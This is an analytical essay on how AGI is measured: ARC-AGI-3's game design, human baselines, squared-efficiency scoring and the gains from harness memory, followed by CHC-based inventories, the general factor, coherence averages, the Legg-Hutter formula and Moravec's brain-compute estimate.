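ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* describes a public game called vc33, in which the player has to change the volumes of objects until they reach marked heights. A newcomer first has to discover that clicking changes the volumes and that the marks are targets. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned. In vc33, the first level takes fewer than five actions and the sixth takes about 50.

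The designers excluded letters, numerals, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also wanted every game to be new, so they considered two games too similar if one program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate programs. They used automated tests to find levels that random play could win, and set a limit of one win in 10,000 attempts, with exceptions for the introductory levels.

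Even with these precautions, the games require slightly more knowledge than infants have. The games have levels, and at least one gives the player three lives. Someone who has played video games will recognise both features immediately and will expect each level to build on the last. Language models have also been trained on a lot of text about video games, so it is unclear whether this favours humans or models.

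### Ten people per game

The foundation tested members of the public of varied ages, education and occupations at a centre in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that nobody told participants the games were a test for AI, and that they got the same brief instructions as the models. Each person had one attempt at a game, limited to 30 minutes, but could restart the current level. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports 486 participants and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, while *Measuring Human Performance* gives 458 participants.

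About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. On this basis it says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, but critics rightly object that this follows from the selection. The foundation has published the results for the 25 public games, which it made easier than the hidden ones. People finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. All ten players finished r11l, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. Only 10 of the 25 games were finished by at least half of the people who tried them.

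The rule of two is also a weak filter. If each person has only a 20 per cent chance of finishing a game, the chance that at least two out of ten will finish it is 62 per cent, so a game that most people would fail to finish would usually be accepted.

ARC Prize replies that its claim is about whether people can solve the games at all, and that five or more people finished most of them. This rules out one worry, that a machine failed at a game because the game was broken or impossible. Chollet adds that many AI benchmarks use people with doctorates as their baseline, whereas his testers were ordinary people with no training for the task. But the paper's opening summary sets the human figure of 100 per cent beside the models' scores of less than 1 per cent, which invites readers to compare two different measures. The human figure is the share of games that at least one person in a panel could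 finish, while the models' scores measure the efficiency of a single system.

Estimates for a typical person are much lower. OpenAI put the average tester's score on the public games at 48 per cent, using the foundation's scoring rule. Earlier versions show a similar pattern. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle was solved by at least one person, but the average person solved 60 per cent of them. On ARC-AGI-1, two testers scored 97 and 98 per cent on the hidden puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). But Solim LeGris and colleagues at New York University found in 2024 that people recruited online averaged 64 per cent on the harder of its two public sets. People were still far ahead of the machines in March 2026, but the machines should be compared with a typical human score of roughly half marks.

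### Squared efficiency

The scoring rule is meant to reward learning quickly over trying everything. For each level a machine completes, it earns

(*h* / *a*)²

where *a* is the number of actions the machine took and *h* is the human baseline for that level. Only moves in the game count, so a model can think for as long as it likes between them. A level score can't exceed 115 per cent. The first level of a game has a weight of 1, the second a weight of 2 and so on, because later levels require a fuller understanding. Here is an invented example with five levels.

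| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Machine's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 15 | 30 | 25% |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 25 | 64% |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | not completed | 0% |

The weighted scores add up to 4.42 out of a possible 15, so the machine gets 29 per cent for the game. Without the squaring it would get 43 per cent. Another rule caps the game score at the weighted share of levels completed, here 10/15 or 67 per cent, so that very efficient play early on can't make up for failing the last level. The total score is the average of all the game scores.

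Accounts of the human baseline differ because the foundation changed it. At launch, *h* was the action count of the second-best player on each level. But in at least one level, a player who made an unlucky early choice could no longer match the lowest count. In April 2026 the foundation therefore switched to the median player, taking the slower of the middle two when the number of players is even. This change and an increase in the cap on level scores from 100 to 115 per cent together raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

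The median still covers only people who completed the level, not those who gave up or ran out of time. METR's human times likewise leave out failed attempts. The baseline is therefore more demanding than the typical tester's performance, especially on late levels that few people reached.

Squaring also compresses low scores. A model that completed only the first level of every six-level game, using three times the baseline number of actions, would score about 0.5 per cent. A model that finished every level with twice the baseline actions would score 25 per cent, and cutting its actions to 1.4 times the baseline would raise its score to about 50 per cent. The score can therefore rise rapidly with a fairly modest reduction in wasted moves.

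The foundation stops a model that uses five times the baseline number of actions on a level, mainly to save money. It calls the effect on scores negligible because a level completed that slowly would earn only 4 per cent. The effect is negligible for that level, but the model also loses any chance of doing better on later levels.

### From 0.5 to 100 per cent

In March 2026 the best models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.1 and 0.5 per cent on the 55 hidden games that the foundation uses to test commercial systems. Much simpler programs had done better in a preview contest the previous summer. The winner, a small network that learned during play which actions changed the screen, scored 12.58 per cent on three hidden games. It explored widely and relied on chance to find a winning sequence, so its score was mainly evidence of how badly the large models were doing.

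GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 still scored below 1 per cent later in the spring, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. In early July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent. OpenAI's researchers found this score puzzling because the same model had solved long-standing mathematical problems and beaten the game Pokémon FireRed.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to the harness, the software that passes inputs to a model, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and conclusions behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted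 the oldest part.

OpenAI changed both features by keeping the reasoning between moves and using compaction, in which the model summarises older material when the record gets too long. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced a sixth as much text. The score was still below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3 per cent with the 30.2 per cent that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored on the official leaderboard, but that leaderboard uses the harder hidden games, so the two scores can't show which model was better.

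In September, the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra with two setups. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model chooses to save between moves. A new "provider adapter" also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the adapter. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels.

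Reports soon compared the 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the older score came from the standard harness, and TNW admits there that it had made the same mistake. On a like-for-like basis, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent in about two months. That is still a very large improvement, and it probably took the model past the average human tester even without the adapter.

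Other companies' models soon followed. The table combines ARC Prize's own results with those reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an account of the foundation's 4 December announcement. All scores are for the hidden games.

| Model | Released or tested (2026) | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
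| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The December announcement also covered the foundation's annual competition, in which teams run open systems on limited hardware without internet access. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56 per cent, but nobody claimed that track's $700,000 grand prize. Yi-Chia Chen scored 91.25 per cent on the hidden puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where the best entry of 2025 had scored 24 per cent. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports Chen's result.

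*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard. The entry uses an open Chinese model, shrunk to fit on one graphics card, which tests its guesses about a game with short bursts of moves. The model then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code in files so that it can consult them later. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices rather than any single component.

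### What a player may remember

A person who works out on the third move that clicking changes the volumes still remembers this on the fourth, along with why she tried it and what she planned to do next. A model in the standard harness retains this only if it wrote it down, so the nearest human equivalent is someone with severe amnesia playing from a notebook.

Firestone advised placing the same restrictions on people and machines. Testers could do this by having a different person make each move after reading notes left by the previous players. Nobody has reported a human score for such a relay, but it would presumably be well below the scores of people who play alone. Models in the standard harness have therefore been compared with people who played under easier conditions. Such differences can matter a lot. In OpenAI's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol's score nearly tripled without any change to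 the model, so its earlier performance had seriously understated its competence.

The foundation had good reason to be cautious about harnesses. Researchers at Duke University had built one around Claude Opus 4.6 with a few public games in mind. It raised the model's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but the score on another game was 0 with or without it. In cases like this, the people who write the harness supply part of the intelligence, and the result does not carry over to other games.

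Retained reasoning is a different kind of help, since it contains no hints about the games. OpenAI's models train with it and use it in the company's ordinary products. Chollet agreed with this distinction in his response to OpenAI, as reported by The Decoder. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings available to every customer. He accepted that settings will differ between companies, as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

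That seems the right rule for comparing machines with people. The adapter tests a system roughly as people use it and gives it something like a human player's memory. The standard harness is more useful for comparing models with one another under the same conditions, but it also favors models that are better at leaving themselves notes. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard harness and loses by two with the adapter.

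Even with the adapter, people and models play under different conditions. A person sees a picture, while the model receives each frame as text, in a grid of thousands of symbols. The person has to finish within half an hour, while the model can reason at length before every move. The first difference favors the person and the second favors the model, but nobody has measured how much each one affects the score.

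### What full marks leave open

The adapter scores are strong evidence that the best models can work out the rules and goal of a small unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people need. According to ARC Prize, Astra turned new games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. Success in these games is better evidence of understanding than a correct grid in the older puzzles, because a superficial rule can produce one right answer by luck but is unlikely to get a player efficiently through six or more levels that keep combining the rules in new ways.

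Chollet's definition measures learning efficiency relative to everything a system has experienced, but ARC-AGI-3 counts only the moves made in the game. Companies can generate imitation games and train on them, as the foundation suspects they did with the older puzzles, and outsiders can't check how much of this has happened. The hidden games are deliberately different from the public ones, which limits how much practice on the public games could help, but a company could also train on games it invents. Human testers also brought decades of experience. Nobody has calculated efficiency by Chollet's definition for humans or AI systems, so the scores can't show which is more efficient in that sense.

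A model can also finish a game in few moves and still be expensive to run. Astra's run at 99.9 per cent cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each. The human testers, who attempted about nine games per session, cost roughly $14 per game plus the $5 bonuses. The cost of running models tends to fall quickly, but in September it was still much cheaper to have a person finish one of these games.

When the ARC Prize foundation released its human data in the spring, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." In September, after Astra's result, it said that it still was not claiming AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world does not. The two statements are compatible if learning simple games as well as people do is necessary for general intelligence but not sufficient. The foundation had also made clear at the launch that a perfect score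 would not prove AGI, so it did not invent the qualification in response to Astra's result.

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argued in the spring that even the latest reasoning models depended on domain knowledge and showed limited ability to cope with new domains. The models' rapid improvement since then is harder to reconcile with that claim. ARC-AGI-1 had lasted five years before a model came close to solving it. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.4 scored 0.2 per cent, and its successor got nearly full marks less than six months later. Either models became much better at handling novelty in those months, or the low scores were due more to limited memory and lack of practice than the foundation believed. The effect of the harness suggests that memory was a large part of the problem.

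The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas, not just applying known ones, according to Faisal. Its designers will find it harder to keep to the principle that every task should be easy for ordinary people. Ten people can show within half an hour that a game is solvable, but most people don't invent anything new in a 90-minute session, and many never do in their careers.

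## Inventories of the whole human mind as a definition of AGI

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system learns small games, so it leaves most human abilities untested. A more direct way to define AGI is to list the main abilities of the human mind and test a machine on all of them. In 2025 a group led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety turned such a list into a score out of 100. In 2026 Google DeepMind proposed a different list, without an overall score. Both groups drew on psychology, where researchers have spent more than a century working out which mental abilities people have and how those abilities are related.

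### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who did well at one mental task tended to do well at others, even when the tasks had little in common. He proposed that all such tasks draw on a single quantity, *g*, for general intelligence. To measure how strong the pattern is, researchers look for the one weighted sum of test scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between people. If there are *k* tests and every pair has the same correlation *r*, this sum accounts for a share of the variation equal to

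(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

If ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.4, the first principal component explains 46 per cent of the variance in scores, compared with 10 per cent if the tests are unrelated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the share is typically 40 to 60 per cent in real data. Researchers have found the pattern in many populations, and values of *g* from independently designed sets of tests can correlate above 0.95. These values also predict success at school and work fairly well.

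Psychologists disagree about what causes the correlations. Arthur Jensen thought *g* reflected something like the speed or efficiency of the brain. Godfrey Thomson had shown in 1916 that the correlations could arise without any general ability. If the mind consists of thousands of small, unrelated skills, and each test draws on a large random selection of them, any two tests will share some skills and their scores will correlate. Krakauer therefore distinguishes the statistical regularity, which is well established, from the claim that a single mental capacity produces it.

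In 1993 John Carroll published a survey of decades of such studies and arranged mental abilities in three layers. The top layer is *g*, the middle layer contains broad abilities, such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and the bottom layer contains narrow ones, such as remembering which words were paired. Kevin McGrew later combined this scheme with earlier work by Raymond Cattell and John Horn to form the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises a version with 16 broad abilities, including smell and touch, and more than 80 narrow ones. Most major intelligence tests are now based at least loosely on the model.

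### Ten domains at 10 per cent each

McGrew also co-wrote, with 32 others, the best-known attempt to apply the model to machines, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a "well-educated adult". It adapts the CHC model into ten domains, leaving out touch and movement, and makes each worth 10 points. A system's AGI score is its total across the domains.

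| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer a card-sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
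| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each domain has smaller parts with their own points. Memory storage, for example, has 4 points for linking new pieces of information, 3 for remembering the gist of a story or film and 3 for exact recall. The definition specifies tasks but has no fixed set of questions, so a tester can use the best questions available and judge the results by hand. This makes it harder for a company to train a model on the answers. Two testers can also reach different totals as a result, which Hendrycks and colleagues accept.

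The "well-educated adult" is a more demanding standard than the phrase suggests. The sample questions cover the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100 per cent stands for someone who has mastered every tested area, so few graduates would reach it. Burnell and colleagues, who wrote the DeepMind proposal, object that existing efforts of this kind lack robust comparisons with human performance. Without such a comparison, nobody knows what an ordinary educated adult would score, so GPT-5's score of 57 does not mean that it was 57 per cent of the way to matching one.

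GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage. It did not retain what it learned from one day to the next, so a user had to supply the background again each time. Developers compensate by giving the model long inputs, which can hold an entire program's code, or by letting it search stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that long inputs require a lot of computation and do not scale to tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

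### No score yet for the models of 2026

Nobody seems to have published an AGI score for a model released in 2026. Hendrycks and colleagues' project page lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still uses the original scores.

Claims about AGI have become much bolder. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. A researcher quoted by Information Age rejected the claim because no definition is stable enough to judge it against. By contrast, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that generality and level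 of intelligence are separate matters. In his view, even the first large language models were general, though barely articulate.

Whether current AI systems count as AGI can depend on the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* examines the claim that they are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only when AGI was defined as good performance on tasks, and not when it was defined as a full profile of human abilities or as efficient learning of new skills.

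Some of GPT-5's low marks probably no longer describe the best models. It scored zero on visual reasoning and on inferring an unstated rule from feedback. The best models now come close to adults on BabyVision's puzzles when they can run code, and they work out the rules of ARC's games in fewer moves than most people.

Memory is harder to judge. An agent that writes notes to a file and reads them the next day could tell a user whom she met the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call this another contortion, and psychologists don't let people consult a diary during a memory test. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because outsiders often can't separate the model from the rest. They acknowledge the drawback that giving a system a calculator then seems to make it more intelligent. Including the tools is better for predicting what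 a system will do in use, but excluding them is better for finding out why it fails, for instance when it has to learn something that is difficult to write down, such as how a particular client likes to negotiate.

Khoja and Hiscott (2025) argue in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that closing most of the remaining gap requires only ordinary research and engineering. Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, gives a 50 per cent chance that some system will score at least 95 by the end of 2028, and 80 per cent by the end of 2030.

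### How an average hides a zero

Adding up ten domains lets a strength in one make up for a weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that this is the wrong way to measure generality, because a system that fails completely at something essential isn't general, however good it is at mathematics. There are other ways to average. For two domains with scores of 90 and 10, the ordinary average is 50. The geometric mean, the square root of 90 × 10, is 30. The harmonic mean, which averages the reciprocals and then takes the reciprocal of the result, is 18. All three belong to one family:

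*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the domain scores as percentages. *M*ₚ is the ordinary average when *p* is 1, the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the harmonic mean when *p* is −1. The lower *p* is, the more a weak domain pulls down the result. Fourati averages *M*ₚ over every value of *p* from −1 to 1, using a version of the scores in which GPT-5's total is 58.

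| Kind of average | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (*p* = 1) | 27 | 58 |
| *p* = 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric (*p* = 0) | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic (*p* = −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Coherence measure (all *p* from −1 to 1) | 7 | 24 |

The coherence measure of 24, compared with an ordinary average of 58, depends heavily on how zeros are treated. The geometric mean of any profile that includes a zero is zero. GPT-5's is 16 only because Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive constant. If the constant were 1 per cent, the geometric mean would be 39 and the coherence measure about 36. Fourati also considers a hypothetical model that is identical to GPT-5 except for a score of 30 per cent in memory storage. Its ordinary average is only 3 points higher, but its coherence measure is about 55. The result therefore depends mostly on one domain, in which the tester has to judge whether GPT-5 scores zero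 or slightly above it.

Fourati notes that a score of 24 is closer than one of 58 to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, where the Pro version scored about 18 per cent. Agreement with one benchmark is weak support for the lower score, especially since GPT-5.6 passed 90 per cent on that benchmark within a year of GPT-5's release.

The case of Henry Molaison suggests that no average would be adequate. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of his temporal lobes to treat his epilepsy, and afterwards he could form almost no lasting memories of new events. Two years later he scored an above-average 112 on an intelligence test, yet he needed care for the rest of his life. An ordinary average of his abilities would hide his disability, while a strict one would rate him close to zero even though he could hold a conversation and do crosswords.

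The total score also depends on how the domains are weighted. People who do well in one domain tend to do well in the others, so almost any sensible weighting ranks them in a similar order. The choice of weights matters more for a system that gets full marks in mathematics and none in memory. If memory storage counted for 30 per cent of the total and the other domains shrank in proportion, GPT-5's score would fall from 57 to 44. Hendrycks and colleagues say that other weights could be reasonable, and that a system with a score of 90 and no memory storage would be "functionally impaired". They recommend publishing the ten domain scores along with the total.

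### A profile in place of a total

Burnell and colleagues do not calculate a total score. They list ten faculties, eight of them basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several of the basic ones. They leave speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware, but they want testers to measure it across all ten.

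The procedure has three steps. First, testers give the system a range of tasks for each faculty and keep the questions private so that no company can train on them. An independent party checks the tasks and the results. Second, a large, representative sample of adults does the same tasks. Third, the testers calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms in each faculty. A system might outperform 95 per cent of people at reasoning but only 20 per cent at social cognition.

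Percentiles solve the problem of the missing human scores, but a set of ten percentiles is easy to misread. Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the median in all ten faculties as able to match at least half of the sample. Most people would not meet that standard. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed the usual bell curve, one in 11 would. A system at the 99th percentile in every faculty would have a profile that perhaps no living person has. This kind of standard is a composite of many people, much like the critics' idealised human that Cameron Buckner complained about. It may still be useful, since an employer can hire different people for different jobs, but describing it as "matches the typical adult" would be misleading.

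No real system has a profile yet. The three profiles in the paper are hypothetical, and Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are scarce for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. They also point out that abilities only partly determine how a system behaves. For example, a profile would not show how willing a system is to take risks, which matters at least as much for safety as its abilities do.

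### Whose scores set the human level

The DeepMind proposal depends on large, careful human baselines, which are rare in AI research. Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed existing baselines in 2025. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) reports that the review found small convenience samples, people and models answering different sets of questions, and no estimates of uncertainty for the human figures. Several of the best-known comparisons have faults like these. ImageNet's human error rate of 5.1 per cent came from one person, and the 100 per cent human accuracy in *Vision language models are blind* was an assumption.

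Sample size matters more for percentiles than for averages. A system that outscores all of 20 people might be only at about the 86th percentile of the population they came from, because 20 random people would all fall below that level about one time in 20. By the same reasoning, researchers would need a system to outscore everyone in a sample of about 300 to show that it is at the 99th percentile. Testing that many people on several tasks for each of ten faculties would take a lot of their time.

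Even a large sample may represent the wrong people. Paid online workers, students and the researchers' colleagues are mostly from rich countries and have more schooling than average. Romero and colleagues want scales that refer to the whole population of the world. If a fraction *p* of humanity would answer a question correctly, its level is

*L* = −log_*B*(*p*)

If *B* is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and one that one person in a hundred can answer is at level 2. Romero and colleagues estimate *B* separately for each of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, so that a given level represents the same rarity for logical reasoning as for knowledge of chemistry.

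Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues use a language model to estimate how the whole world would perform. They start with published results from sources such as PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. They give the model each question, a description of the people who answered it and their success rate. The model then estimates the world's success rate, allowing for age, access to education, forgetting after school and several other factors. If 60 per cent of the pupils answered correctly and the model estimates 30 per cent for the world, the question's level rises from 0.22 to 0.52 on a base-10 logarithmic scale.

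Romero and colleagues checked the method where they had detailed data, by having the model estimate a full sample's result from the result for one group within it. The best versions made small errors and mostly kept the questions in the right order of difficulty. This is encouraging, but everyone in the full samples had taken a test, so the check doesn't show whether the model is right about people no tester has reached, such as elderly farmers who never went to school. Language models learn from text, and these people have written very little of it. A mistake about them would also affect the scale used to measure other language models.

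On the recalibrated scales, the models were further ahead of people in knowledge than in other abilities. This result probably holds despite the doubts above, and the GPT-5 scores show a similar imbalance.

The right human baseline depends on the purpose of the comparison. A bank that wants to know whether a model can replace its analysts should compare the model with analysts rather than with the world population.

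### A factor among people and a factor among machines

A more basic objection is that the CHC model describes differences between people. Spearman's correlations show that someone with a large vocabulary is likely to be good at puzzles, but not that either ability requires the other, and certainly not in a machine built differently. Researchers can investigate whether AI systems have a general factor of their own by treating models as the test takers and benchmarks as the tests.

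Krakauer collected the scores of 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, with many gaps in the data. On five benchmarks for which 19 models had complete results, one component accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in scores, far more than in people. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac had earlier found a figure of 66 per cent across 591 models. Krakauer then repeated the analysis for different periods, using four benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming.

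| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of the main component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets the fall as specialisation, because in the last period companies introduced reasoning models that were much better at hard mathematics than at recalling facts. That is plausible, but four models can't establish it, as Krakauer acknowledges. With four models and four tests, even random scores can easily produce a main component of about 64 per cent.

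The high figures are also less impressive than they look. If a researcher tested children aged 4 to 14 together, reading ability would correlate strongly with shoe size because both increase with age. Similarly, models' scores on different tests correlate partly because later models are better at everything than early ones. Most models also learn from overlapping text, and companies tune them for the benchmarks they expect will be used. Ilić and Gignac prefer to call what their factor measures "achievement" rather than intelligence.

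A strong factor makes a single number a useful summary. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into an index on which GPT-5 scores 150 points and Claude Fable 5, released ten months later, scores about 162. But a factor can only summarise the abilities that the tests cover. None of the benchmarks in Krakauer's five-test analysis measures hearing or whether a model remembers what happened last week. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the mathematics score rose from 4 points to 10 while the memory storage score stayed at zero, so progress on exam-like tests is a poor guide to progress on the rest of the inventory.

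A test can also measure different things in a person and a machine. Repeating ten digits strains a person's working memory, but a language model still has the digits in its input when it answers. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, warns that even comparing families of models requires evidence that the questions keep the same meaning across them. As an example of a failed inference from design to use, Reynolds cites vendors who advertised legal research tools as free of invented answers because of how they had built them. A later evaluation found such errors on more than 17 per cent of queries. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their AGI score does not directly predict automation.

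### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, go further and reject the idea of a single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and consider it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. There are enormously many of both, so anyone who wants a single score has to sort them into types and decide how much each type counts. Two about equally reasonable formulas might give the same system very different scores.

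They argue that choosing the tasks people care about does not avoid the problem, because it only builds in a human preference. They ask why apes shouldn't be the standard, and note that people would do badly on a test set by dolphins. They call the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar" intelligence and the machine pattern "strange". A strange intelligence can be far better than any person at one task and then make a mistake on the next that no child would make.

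An absurd error on one task does not show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't show that people lack it. A high score on an IQ test also does not show that a language model has the other abilities that usually accompany such a score in people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also agree with the philosopher Susan Schneider that AI may never go through a roughly humanlike stage, so anyone who waits for that stage as a warning of superintelligence could wait too long.

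Hendrycks and colleagues defend a human scale while conceding that its weights are a matter of convention. They justify the human reference by saying that people are the only existing example of general intelligence. They also worry that workarounds for particular weaknesses lead people to assume that intelligence is too uneven to study systematically. Romero and colleagues observe that many units of measurement rest on agreement. The metre, for example, works well even though it began as a chosen fraction of the distance from the North Pole to the equator.

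The comparison with the metre is only partly convincing. Changing the unit of length never changes which of two objects is longer, whereas changing the weights given to memory and mathematics can change which of two minds scores higher, though only if each mind is better than the other at something. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten domains, so no choice of positive weights puts GPT-4 ahead. Many statements about progress therefore hold despite Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument. The argument is a much stronger objection to statements about when AI will reach the human level, because people and machines each have large advantages over the other.

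Calling an AI system's intelligence "strange" should not excuse all of its weaknesses. Mistaking an altered photograph of a panda for a gibbon is an isolated oddity, but an inability to learn from last week affects almost any job that lasts longer than a week, even if the system has a different kind of intelligence.

### A definition without people

An earlier definition tried to avoid the human reference completely. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this into a formula:

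Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) · *V*(π, μ)

The formula scores an agent, π, without referring to people. The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and that gives rewards totaling at most 1. *V* is the average total reward the agent receives in that environment. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, and simpler environments count for more. An environment with a 5-bit program has a weight of 1/32, and one with a 15-bit program has 1/32,768. A thermostat does well in a few environments and gets a tiny score, while a system that can work out the rules of almost any environment gets a high one.

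Nobody can use the formula directly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe therefore proposed a related but practical test in 2010. According to the AGI Society, it puts agents in automatically generated environments and allows for large differences in their speed.

The weights are a deeper problem because they depend on program length, which varies with the programming language. If a change of language makes one environment's program 10 bits shorter, that environment counts 1,024 times as much. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that an agent that is optimal under one language can score near the bottom of the scale under another. The formula removes the bias towards human tasks but still requires someone to choose the weights, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel would expect. Its scores are also hard to connect to anything people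 want to know, since most of the weight falls on environments much simpler than a kitchen or an office. Legg is now an author of Google DeepMind's ten-faculty proposal, and Hernández-Orallo is an author of the attempt to calibrate scales to the world's population.

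## The brain's processing rate as a forecast

To predict when machines will match people, some researchers estimate how many operations the brain performs each second, or how much data it takes in, and then work out when computers will handle as much. An inventory of abilities, by contrast, can only be used to score a machine that already exists.

### The price of a retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec made one of the best-known early estimates of the brain's processing rate. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it unusually well and engineers had written robot-vision programs that did similar work.

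About a million nerve fibres carry signals from the retina to the brain. Moravec assumed that each fibre reports, ten times a second, whether there is an edge or a movement in its own small patch of the image. A robot-vision program needed about 100 computer instructions for one such detection. The cost of matching the retina was therefore

1,000,000 fibres × 10 reports per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second

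The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so Moravec estimated the whole brain's processing rate at 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) instructions per second. The largest supercomputers of 1998 could perform a few trillion. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense once that much computing power cost about $1,000, and expected this in the 2020s.

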